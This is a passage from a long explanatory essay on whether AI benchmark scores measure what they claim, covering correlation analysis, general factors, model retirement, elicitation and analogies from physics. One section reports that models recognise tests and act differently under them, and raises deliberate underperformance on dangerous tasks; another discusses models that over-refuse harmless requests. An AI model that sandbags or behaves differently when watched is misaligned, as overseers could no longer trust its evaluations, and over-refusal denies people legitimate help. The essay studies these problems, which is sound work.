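The growth curves differ most clearly at long horizons, where METR has the fewest tasks. AI models with true horizons of 100 hours and 1,000 hours would both pass nearly everything in the January suite. To tell the curves apart, METR would need tasks that take people weeks, and enough people willing to be timed on them.

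## What can scores from many models show about what a benchmark measures?

AI evaluators can give the same two benchmarks to fifty models and check whether the models that do well on one also do well on the other. Laboratories that measure Newton's constant can't do this, because the constant has only one value and they can compare only their estimates of it. Psychologists have used correlations between tests for over a century, because they have many people to test and no standard measure of traits such as intelligence, and they have learned that these correlations are easy to misinterpret.

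### Separating the concept from the method

A score depends on what the questions are about and on how the model has to answer them. Two multiple-choice tests might rank models alike because both measure reasoning, or only because some models cope badly with multiple choice. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed a way to tell these apart. Researchers measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and tabulate every correlation. In this invented example, evaluators test many models on reasoning and knowledge, using multiple-choice questions and written answers that an AI judge grades:

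| | Reasoning, choice | Knowledge, choice | Reasoning, written | Knowledge, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, choice | (0.90) | | | |
| Knowledge, choice | 0.55 | (0.92) | | |
| Reasoning, written | 0.70 | 0.35 | (0.85) | |
| Knowledge, written | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.50 | (0.88) |

The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, which show how well each test agrees with a repeat of itself.

Convergent validity means that measures of the same concept agree even when they use different methods. In the table, the two reasoning measures correlate at 0.70 and the two knowledge measures at 0.68. Discriminant validity means that measures of different concepts agree less than measures of the same concept do. Multiple-choice reasoning passes this test because it correlates at 0.70 with written reasoning, but at only 0.55 with multiple-choice knowledge and 0.30 with written knowledge. The method also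 affects the correlations, since reasoning and knowledge correlate at 0.50 or 0.55 when measured by the same method, but at 0.30 or 0.35 when measured by different methods.

Campbell and Fiske found that few real tests did this well. In one study of laboratory animals, hunger and thirst correlated at 0.87 when the experimenter measured both with an activity wheel, about as high as each measure's correlation with a repeat of itself. Hunger measured with the wheel correlated at only 0.48 with hunger measured in a different apparatus. The wheel probably measured mostly how much an animal liked to run.

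A test can also fail because it correlates too well with a test of something else. Parts of a "social intelligence" test from the 1930s correlated with each other at only 0.23 to 0.31, slightly less on average than they correlated with different parts of a mental alertness test. That left little reason to treat social intelligence as a separate ability.

Campbell and Fiske point out that what counts as the method depends on the tester's purpose. Someone measuring reasoning would treat skill at multiple choice as an unwanted effect of the method, but someone studying how models take exams would treat it as the trait to be measured.

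### Shared names and shared formats

AI benchmarks rarely come in matched sets like those in the table. Desai and colleagues instead grouped 56 existing benchmarks by what their creators set out to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge or bias. They dropped four that barely separated the best models from the typical one, and the four that ranked models differently from HELM. They then ranked 53 models on each of the other 48 and correlated the rankings.

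Some of the bias benchmarks come close to a real matrix because they score gender bias and racial bias separately. If these scores measured what their names suggest, two benchmarks' scores for gender bias should agree better than one benchmark's scores for gender and racial bias. Instead, correlations within a benchmark were on average 0.72 higher than correlations between benchmarks with the same target. Hunger and thirst in the activity wheel showed a similar pattern.

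Many other safety benchmarks assigned to the same concept also correlated weakly with each other. For refusal (declining harmful requests), safety detection and bias, the correlations were often close to zero or negative. Correlations between capability benchmarks that shared a concept were 0.29 higher on average. Except for summarisation, however, these benchmarks correlated just as strongly with capability benchmarks for other concepts. Reasoning and knowledge therefore showed convergent validity but not discriminant validity.

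The test setup may have helped blur that distinction. The researchers allowed only five tokens for each multiple-choice answer, so a model that normally writes out its reasoning had to pick a letter immediately. Several of the reasoning benchmarks were multiple-choice, including one built from law school admission puzzles, and under this limit they may have measured quick judgment more than reasoning. Rerunning them with room for longer answers would show whether reasoning then separates from knowledge.

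The BBQ benchmark seems to be mislabeled as a test of social bias. One question, for example, describes a man and a woman who go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong, when the text doesn't say. A model might pick the man because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Model rankings by accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks. The difference in correlation was 0.15 (interval from 0.07 to 0.23).

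Desai and colleagues also tested whether a shared answer format predicts agreement between benchmarks better than a shared concept does. For the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, they fitted a regression that predicts the correlation between two benchmarks from whether they share a format and whether they share a concept. The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they reduced format to two categories, benchmarks scored by an AI judge and all others, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the concept coefficient fell to about zero.

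This contrast is hard to interpret because every benchmark in the comparison that uses an AI judge tests refusal, and all but one of the refusal benchmarks use a judge. The regression therefore has very little data for separating the effect of judge scoring from the effect of testing refusal rather than a capability. The one exception, a multiple-choice refusal test, grouped with the other multiple-choice benchmarks, which supports the format explanation. A proper test would put the same refusal questions into both multiple-choice and judge-scored formats, and do the same with reasoning questions.

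### One factor behind most scores

Reasoning and knowledge may be hard to separate because something more general drives both scores. Factor analysis looks for a few hidden quantities that would explain why scores vary together. With a single factor g, two standardised scores are

x = a·g + e₁ and y = b·g + e₂.

The loadings a and b measure how strongly each score depends on the factor g, and e₁ and e₂ are unrelated leftovers. If g has a variance of 1, the correlation between the scores is a × b, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 give a correlation of 0.72.

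AI models' benchmark scores usually have one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that this factor accounted for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, used a related method and found 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. When people take cognitive tests, one factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in their scores.

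A dominant factor can reflect many shared skills rather than a single ability. Krakauer cites an old explanation from the psychologist Godfrey Thomson that tests correlate because they sample overlapping sets of skills. If two benchmarks each draw equally on 100 small, unrelated skills and have 72 of them in common, their scores will correlate at 0.72 even though no general ability exists.

The factor might also reflect the size of the models. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 sets of puzzles from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. One factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the puzzle sets shared. Parameter count, the usual measure of a model's size, explained 47% of the variation in that factor.

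To separate ability from size, Kearns fitted a curve predicting each score from the number of parameters, then correlated the residuals. The average correlation between puzzle sets fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size therefore explains part of the correlation, but among models of similar size, one that is good at some puzzles still tends to be good at others.

Kearns then built a statistical model in which size influences several capabilities, and the scores depend on those capabilities plus some error specific to each puzzle set. The largest factor's share dropped from 72% to 41%, and Kearns concludes that the general factor had been a proxy for size. The drop is poor evidence for this, because the new model also converted the scores to a logistic scale, and the share was already 41% with that conversion alone and size left out.

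Kearns's model also predicted scores on puzzle sets it had not used, with an average squared error of 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a rival method. The difference was not statistically significant, and one of the 19 sets accounted for about 70% of it.

### Do economic benchmarks measure something separate?

Some newer benchmarks imitate paid professional work or long tasks with tools, and buyers may reasonably hope that these "economic" benchmarks measure something that exam-style ones don't. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) checked this with twelve benchmarks, four of them economic, and 96 model configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. Unusually, the study applied two tests to the same data and got opposite answers.

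In one test, Zhu checked whether the economic benchmarks form a factor of their own, keeping a factor only if it explained more variation than would be expected in random data of the same size. The largest factor passed easily, explaining as much variation as 9.5 of the twelve benchmarks. The second explained less than one benchmark's worth, below the roughly 1.6 that could occur in random data. Only the largest factor passed, both before and after an adjustment for release date, so there was no separate economic factor.

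When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the four economic benchmarks all loaded on the same one. But a test of general knowledge loaded on that factor more strongly than two of the economic benchmarks did, so "economic" would be a doubtful name for it.

The other test was whether several factors predict a hidden score better than one index does. Zhu removed each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. With linear methods, a simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. Using three factors instead of the average reduced squared error by 0.037, with an interval from 0.019 to 0.055.

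The result reversed when Zhu used methods based on decision trees, which predict by repeatedly splitting the data into groups. The three-factor version then had a squared error 0.18 to 0.23 higher than the single index. The tree methods were less accurate than the linear ones even with the single index, probably because 96 configurations are too few to split many times. The linear result is more believable, but the advantage of several factors depends on the prediction method.

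The two tests can disagree without either being faulty, because a small second dimension can improve predictions slightly and still be too weak to count as a factor. The improvement was slightly larger on average for the eight other benchmarks than for the four economic ones. This is evidence that one index misses something, but not that what it misses relates to economic work. Zhu notes that a sharper test would hide all four economic benchmarks at once, since the prediction for each one could draw on the other three. Checking whether the economic benchmarks predict performance on real professional tasks would be better still.

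### Quantities that rise together

Release date is a large part of why AI scores correlate. Zhu found that it explained about half of the variation in the main factor. Adjusting every score for release date lowered that factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the interval for the drop (−5.3 to 32.7 points) included zero.

Two distinct quantities can correlate almost perfectly for this reason alone. Imagine two abilities that have nothing to do with each other, except that AI companies improve both by 10 points a year. Individual models scatter around each trend with a standard deviation of 3 points. Among models released evenly over four years, the trend contributes a variance of 40²/12, or about 133, and the scatter contributes 9. The correlation between the two abilities is

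133/(133 + 9) ≈ 0.94.

Among models released within the same three months, the trend contributes a variance of only about 0.5, so the correlation falls to 0.5/(0.5 + 9), or about 0.05.

One remedy is to compare models of about the same age, but few studies have enough of them. Krakauer found that the leading component's share of the variation fell from 92% for models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% for models released after September 2024. The later group had only four models, however, and random scores for four models on four benchmarks would give roughly 60%. Desai and colleagues split their models at October 2024 and still couldn't separate the capability concepts in either half. But each half covered about a year or more of releases and models of very different sizes, so the scores could still have risen together within it.

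Models of the same age may also be so similar that noise hides their real differences. Even two good tests of the same quantity would then correlate weakly. To rule this out, evaluators can give the same models a new set of questions for each benchmark. If each benchmark's new ranking matches its old one but the two benchmarks rank the models differently, they probably measure different things.

Adjusting for date also has a drawback, because newer models really are more capable. If two benchmarks measure a single ability that has improved steadily, the adjustment removes much of the evidence that they do. The remaining evidence is still useful when someone proposes a new quantity. *AGC-Bench* (2026) proposes a general factor for creativity based on 83 models and reports that the factor's structure remains after controlling for general capability. Desai and colleagues didn't remove the general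 factor, but they suggest doing so as a next step. If reasoning benchmarks still agreed more with each other than with knowledge benchmarks after that, it would be good evidence for a separate reasoning ability.

An experiment could settle more than any adjustment. Researchers could train one copy of a model on facts and another on logic problems. Suppose two benchmarks had always correlated at 0.95. If each copy improved mainly on a different one, the benchmarks would measure distinct quantities, at least for those models. Scores from commercial models may never show this, because companies try to improve everything at once. A high correlation therefore can't replace the assumption that both benchmarks measure the same quantity.

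A negative correlation is ambiguous too. Desai and colleagues found that models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless ones that sound dangerous, with an average correlation of −0.42. They treat refusal and over-refusal as clearly distinct, but a single general readiness to refuse would also raise one score and lower the other. Models that do well on both would be better evidence of a second quantity, the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

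### The same ranking at different levels

A high correlation between two sets of scores does not show that their levels agree. Suppose three models pass 80%, 60% and 40% of a benchmark's automatic tests, and human reviewers accept half of each model's passing work. The reviewers' scores are then 40%, 30% and 20%, which correlate perfectly with the test scores. Either set could be used to choose the best model, but anyone who relied on the test scores to decide whether a model can work without review would be badly misled.

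Zhu gives a real example from a price index for AI services that depends on benchmark scores. Leaving out benchmarks that may have leaked into training data hardly changed the ranking of models (rank correlation 0.998), but it moved the index by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of about 1.6. To find an error in level, evaluators need to compare the scores with those a trusted grader gives the same work, as METR did with project maintainers.

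### Why tests with the same name disagree

A weak correlation between two bias benchmarks could simply be noise. Random error shrinks a correlation according to

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂),

where R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two tests. If the observed correlation is 0.40 and both reliabilities are 0.5, the true correlation is 0.80, and the tests mostly agree about which models are biased. If both reliabilities are 0.95, the true correlation is only 0.42. Evaluators can estimate reliability by repeating each test with new questions of the same kind. The number of models matters as well. With 53 models, an observed correlation can easily be 0.14 too high or too low by chance, so a slightly negative value doesn't show that two tests conflict.

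If the tests are reliable but disagree, one of them may be a poor test of its concept, as BBQ's accuracy score may be for bias. Researchers could check by training one copy of a model on stereotyped text and weakening another copy's reasoning in some unrelated way. Scores on a good test of bias should change mainly in the copy trained on stereotypes. If BBQ accuracy fell mainly in the copy with weaker reasoning, the benchmark would need a label other than bias.

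Alternatively, both tests may be sound and the concept may have several parts. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies. It adds up five signs, such as heart rate and muscle tone, and each is worth measuring even if it doesn't correlate with the others. Bias could be similar, since a model might treat job applicants fairly and still repeat stereotypes in stories.

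To find out whether bias has separate parts, researchers would have to name the parts in advance and have at least two teams write tests for each. If tests of fair hiring agree with each other but not with tests of stereotyping, bias has parts, and a single bias score depends on how someone weights them. If two reliable tests of something as narrow as fair hiring still disagree, either one of them is faulty or "fair hiring" also needs a more exact definition.

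## Where does the comparison with physics break down?

Every proton has the same radius, so physicists who doubted the muonic result of 2010 could keep measuring the same quantity for the next fifteen years. AI evaluators often can't retest the same model, because companies update their models, stop offering them and replace them with more capable ones. Successive estimates of "AI capability" therefore have no fixed value to converge on.

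A model with fixed weights is more like a particular object, such as a metal bar. Two laboratories that measure the bar's length under the same conditions should get results that agree, but both need access to that bar.

### Models that outsiders can no longer test

Access to a model often ends soon after a result appears. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, collected 8,931 mentions of specific models from the abstracts of 5,242 papers. In about 42% of these mentions, the company had retired the model before the paper came out or was due to retire it within two years. Open-weight models have no retirement date. Among mentions of commercial models whose versions the researchers could track, the share was about 54%.

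In METR's work on grading, its staff judged 15 pieces of code by Claude 3.7 Sonnet unready to merge. A sceptic might suspect that one round of comments would have fixed most of them. An outside team can't test this by running the same agent again through Anthropic's service, because Anthropic retired the model in February 2026.

Withdrawing a model can also leave a suspected method error unresolved. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, tested how consistently eight open models turn a prompt into a structured list of its rules. The company hosting them withdrew four within ten weeks. Their weights still exist, but running them elsewhere tests a slightly different system. An earlier version of the study reported that models from two other developers, DeepSeek and Zhipu, were inaccessible. Sarkar later noticed that the test software recorded any answer slower than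 60 seconds as a failed connection, which would exclude models that reason at length. By then the host had withdrawn those models too, so Sarkar couldn't try a longer limit and retracted the claim without establishing the cause.

Sarkar had saved 293 raw outputs and could still check them against the rules marked in the prompts. About one in five of the items that models labelled as copied matched no marked rule. Saved outputs therefore let later researchers change the grader or the statistical analysis, but not the scaffold, the budget or the number of attempts.

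METR ran into the same problem when it revised its time horizon test in January 2026. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and moved to new software, but re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some were no longer available. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR acknowledged a "slight change in the quantity being estimated".

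METR could look for the source of such changes in models it could still run. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes with the old tasks and software, 116 minutes with the new tasks on the old software, and 119 minutes with both new. These estimates have wide intervals, but they suggest that the tasks mattered more than the software. Nobody can make this comparison for a model that is no longer available.

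Archived open weights would keep such comparisons possible. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) found that the only obstacle to reproduction specific to language models was that some models had been withdrawn, and this happened only with commercial models. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) recommends including at least one open model in every study to keep part of the study repeatable.

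An archived model could also serve as a reference object. Until 2019 a metal cylinder near Paris defined the kilogram, and laboratories compared their own standards with it. A model's weights can be copied exactly, so every laboratory could have an identical reference. Suppose laboratory A scores a new model at 74% and laboratory B scores it at 66%. If they also score the archived model at 52% and 44%, the same eight-point gap suggests a difference between their procedures. If both score the archived model at 52%, the gap is specific to the new model, and they should check whether they tested the same version of it.

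Using a reference model to compare procedures works only if each procedure affects the reference model and the model being tested alike, and a scaffold's effect can depend on the model. Evaluators also can't detect a difference between two graders with a reference model that fails every task, so they would need to add stronger reference models as tests get harder. Keeping a model's weights isn't enough to make it usable as a reference later. GPT-2's weights are public, but METR didn't re-estimate its horizon because the model would have needed major changes to the scaffold.

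### Predictions without a theory

Astronomers could predict that crowding would get worse with distance because they understood how the light of neighbouring stars overlaps. Evaluators have no comparable theory of how an ability produces a score. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily a score can mislead without one.

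Their example is a personality test, which might ask people to rate from 1 to 5 how talkative they are and, elsewhere, how quiet they are. The test reverses the second rating before averaging the two, so a model that answers 4 to everything gets a 4 and a 2, which average 3. Human averages on one widely used test lie between about 2.9 and 3.7, so the model appears to have an ordinary personality even though its answers contradict each other.

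Psychologists look for this kind of failure by testing measurement invariance. Subjects with the same level of a trait should have the same distribution of answers whatever group they belong to:

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ).

Here F is the distribution of the answers X, ξ is the level of the trait and g is the group. Sühr and colleagues conclude that if people and models don't satisfy this equation, either the test is flawed or the trait is different in the two groups. Tal described the same choice for two procedures that disagree.

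The lack of a theory mainly makes it harder to predict where a gap should grow. This is less of a problem for method errors, because evaluators understand their procedures better than they understand capabilities. They can predict without a theory of reasoning that a limit of 25 tokens should hurt models that explain themselves before answering, and that a leaked answer key should help only on the leaked questions. They can rarely make such definite predictions from the claim that two benchmarks measure different abilities. Evaluators therefore often infer a second quantity only because none of the errors they suspected explains the gap, and they would reach the same conclusion if the cause were an error nobody had thought of.

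### Capabilities that depend on conditions

Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, describe what a theory of capabilities would need to cover. They argue that a capability is a disposition, a property defined by what would happen under certain conditions. A wine glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would break if something hit it hard enough. Similarly, a model's ability at arithmetic is the way its chance of a correct answer changes as the problems get harder. They write this chance as

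p(v | π, θ),

where v is the behaviour, π stands for the conditions and θ for the properties of the system.

An average score doesn't show how the result depends on the conditions. Voudouris and colleagues compare it to measuring the temperature of tea by dipping in eight objects, including tubes of unknown liquids, a piece of chocolate and two people's hands. If five react, the tea's temperature is recorded as 62.5%. Hotter tea would generally score higher, but the number also depends on which objects someone happened to have.

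Voudouris and colleagues propose that evaluators decide in advance which features make a task hard, measure those features without looking at how AI systems perform, and then vary them systematically. METR's time horizon roughly follows this approach, with task length as the feature that varies. But Nguyen and Fithian's analysis showed that length is only a rough proxy for difficulty. Voudouris and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows which features matter, and point out that early thermometry made progress even with mistaken theories of heat.

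Their account has a consequence for elicitation that they don't draw. Gold dissolves in a mixture of nitric and hydrochloric acid but not in water, so chemists who call the same lump soluble and insoluble can both be right if they mean different liquids. "Solves the problem when asked plainly" and "solves the problem after a week of work on the prompt" may likewise be different dispositions of one model. If so, elicitation helps determine both what an evaluator measures and how well.

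The point about elicitation is compatible with treating dispositions as intrinsic to a system, as Voudouris and colleagues do, as long as a disposition's definition includes its conditions. They say that a glass remains fragile inside a protective box, and one might similarly object that a clumsy prompt only hides an ability the model has all along. The glass would break under a direct blow whether or not it is in the box, but the glass and box together might survive the same blow.

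This makes experiments that change one factor harder to interpret. If better prompting raises a score from 55% to 70%, the 55% may be a poor estimate of the capability that the 70% measures, or a good estimate of a different one. Physicists could calculate the correction for a warm caesium clock, but nobody can calculate how a model would score with perfect elicitation. A test that tries to find the model's maximum therefore gives only a lower limit.

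Evaluators can make the limit more informative by plotting the score against the effort or budget used for elicitation. A score that has leveled off is better evidence of a maximum than one that is still rising, though an untried method might raise it further.

### Systems that respond to being measured

Unlike a measurement of the electron's charge, a published benchmark gives companies a reason to change what is being measured. *How to game the METR plot* argues that a company could lengthen its model's time horizon by training it on machine learning and cybersecurity tasks like METR's, though the post doesn't show that any company did this. When the post appeared, only 14 tasks covered the most important range of lengths, so each extra success raised a model's success rate in that range by about seven percentage points.

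Such training need not involve leaked answers, and the model might really get better at tasks of that kind. Its horizon would then be accurate for METR's suite but a worse guide to other software work. Writing new private tasks to the same specification wouldn't reveal the problem, because the model would do well on those too. A better check is whether the improvement carries over to tasks that require related skills but look quite different.

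Benchmarks also change in response to models. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis points out that designers choose questions that can separate current and upcoming systems. This is one reason to suspect that part of the apparent acceleration in 2024 came from the tests. Keeping some old tests and reference models in use would help reveal this effect, though old tests tell us little once every new model gets nearly full marks.

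A model may behave differently because it recognises a test. Since 2025, AI developers and outside testers have reported models writing in their reasoning that a scenario is probably a test, and some experiments have found that this recognition affects behaviour. The problem is most serious for estimates of propensities, meaning what a system tends to do rather than what it can do. Two laboratories could get identical results from a safety test and still have measured only how the model behaves when it recognises a test. A model that deliberately did badly on a dangerous task would cause the same problem for a capability estimate.

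A model's ability to recognize tests also makes it harder to change one factor at a time. An evaluator who replaces a toy database with a realistic one to make a task more difficult might unintentionally remove a sign that the task is a test.

Engineers have faced this problem with machines designed to pass tests. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise the standard emissions test and pollute less during it. Any number of laboratories could have repeated that test and got the same result. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring emissions with portable instruments while driving the cars on ordinary roads.

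AI evaluators can compare test results with records of ordinary use, and they can keep a task the same while varying the cues that suggest it is a test. If a model's behaviour changes when only those cues change, its behaviour under test and its behaviour in use are distinct quantities. A test score may then be accurate for behaviour under test but a badly wrong estimate of behaviour in use.

### Measuring the Earth without a shared theory

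Physical scientists have sometimes made progress while disagreeing about the theory behind their measurements. Ohnesorge (2023), in *The Epistemic Privilege of Measurement*, studies attempts between the 1680s and 1720s to determine how far the Earth departs from a sphere. The estimates disagreed even about the direction of the departure:

| Source | Basis of the estimate | Equatorial radius compared with polar radius |
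|---|---|---|
| Isaac Newton | Universal gravitation, supported by pendulum measurements | Longer by 1 part in 230, or about 28 km |
| Christiaan Huygens | A rival theory of gravity, supported by clocks at sea | Longer by 1 part in 578, or about 11 km |
| Giovanni and Jacques Cassini | Surveys of distances in France | Shorter by 1 part in 95, or about 67 km |

Newton held that all matter attracts all other matter, but Huygens thought this absurd, and the Cassinis distrusted all such theories. They could still find possible faults in each other's measurements. A pendulum clock that kept time in Paris lost two and a half minutes a day near the equator, where gravity is weaker. Huygens suspected that the pendulums in earlier experiments had swung too widely to keep regular time. Newton attributed some of the differences between pendulum results to heat, which lengthens a pendulum.

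The Cassinis had found that a degree of latitude, roughly 111 kilometres, was about 190 metres shorter in the north of France than farther south. In 1724 Newton's supporter John Desaguliers objected that the two stretches lay next to each other, so the length of a degree should hardly differ between them on any theory. Errors in allowing for the height of the surveying stations could be larger than the difference the Cassinis were trying to detect. Comparing places far apart in latitude would be better.

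French expeditions later measured a degree of latitude in Lapland and near the equator in South America. A degree was about a kilometre longer in the north, which meant that the Earth was flattened at the poles. Desaguliers's argument needed only the geometry of a slightly squashed or stretched sphere. People can therefore predict where a disagreement should grow without agreeing on its deeper cause.

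Ohnesorge attributes this kind of progress to scientists' assumptions that measurements under the same conditions should give the same result, and that differences in results between conditions should either follow a law or come from some disturbance. AI evaluators can assume the same. *Pluralizing measurement*, another study of geodesy, adds that scientists gained control over disturbances by introducing methods based on different physical effects. An AI evaluator might similarly compare benchmark scores with controlled trials and records of real work.

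This is good evidence against the claim that measurement has to wait for a theory of intelligence. But the geodesists had advantages that AI evaluators lack. Later expeditions could measure the same Earth, and its shape didn't depend on who was measuring it. The geodesists also agreed to describe that shape as an ellipsoid, whose departure from a sphere can be expressed as one number. AI evaluators have no comparable agreement on how to describe capabilities. Lewis also notes that AI has few counterparts to the freezing and boiling points that anchored early thermometers.

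### One number or several

Some concepts may never reduce to one quantity. Cartwright and Runhardt (2014), in *Measurement*, discuss civil war, whose cases resemble each other in various ways without sharing a single defining feature. Researchers often require a minimum number of deaths, but whether a conflict qualifies can depend on the threshold they choose and whether they count civilians. No fact of nature makes one rule correct. "Ability to automate AI research" seems to be this kind of concept.

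One way to represent such a concept is a table with a row for each of its parts. Separate rows keep strengths in one part from hiding weaknesses in another, and they can reveal causes that a broad category conceals. Cartwright and Runhardt report that studies of civil wars in general found little or no connection with ethnic diversity, while a study limited to ethnic civil wars did find one. Similarly, a combined measure of programming could hide that an AI tool helps people write code but not review it.

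A single index requires weights, and the choice of weights can change which model ranks first. Sühr and colleagues mention that the benchmark MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Suppose model A gets 80% of the law questions and 40% of the chemistry questions right, while model B gets 70% and 80%. Averaged over all these questions, A leads by 74% to 71%. If the two subjects count equally, B leads by 75% to 60%. Both averages are calculated correctly, and nobody can determine from the benchmark's name which one to use.

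Still, there are good reasons to want one number. A table ranks two models only when one is at least as good in every row, which seldom happens if there are many rows. Cartwright and Runhardt also warn that a large collection of measures confuses readers, makes it harder to build on earlier studies and lets people report only the results that suit them. An index with fixed weights lets researchers track change over time. The United Nations' Human Development Index, for example, combines life expectancy, education and income.

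Either narrow measures or a broad index can be useful for prediction. Cartwright and Runhardt argue that prediction generally requires narrow concepts with definite causes and effects, since the parts of a broad concept may behave differently. But in Zhu's study of AI benchmarks, a simple average of the other scores predicted a hidden score about as well as three factors did. An index may work well while companies improve most abilities together, then become less useful if their models specialise.

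Cartwright and Runhardt think the choice depends on the purpose, and this seems right for AI too. Someone tracking the general pace of progress needs an index, preferably with weights fixed before the results are known. Someone deciding whether a model is safe to release needs separate results for its most dangerous abilities, because being bad at chemistry doesn't reduce the risk from a model that is very good at breaking into computer networks.
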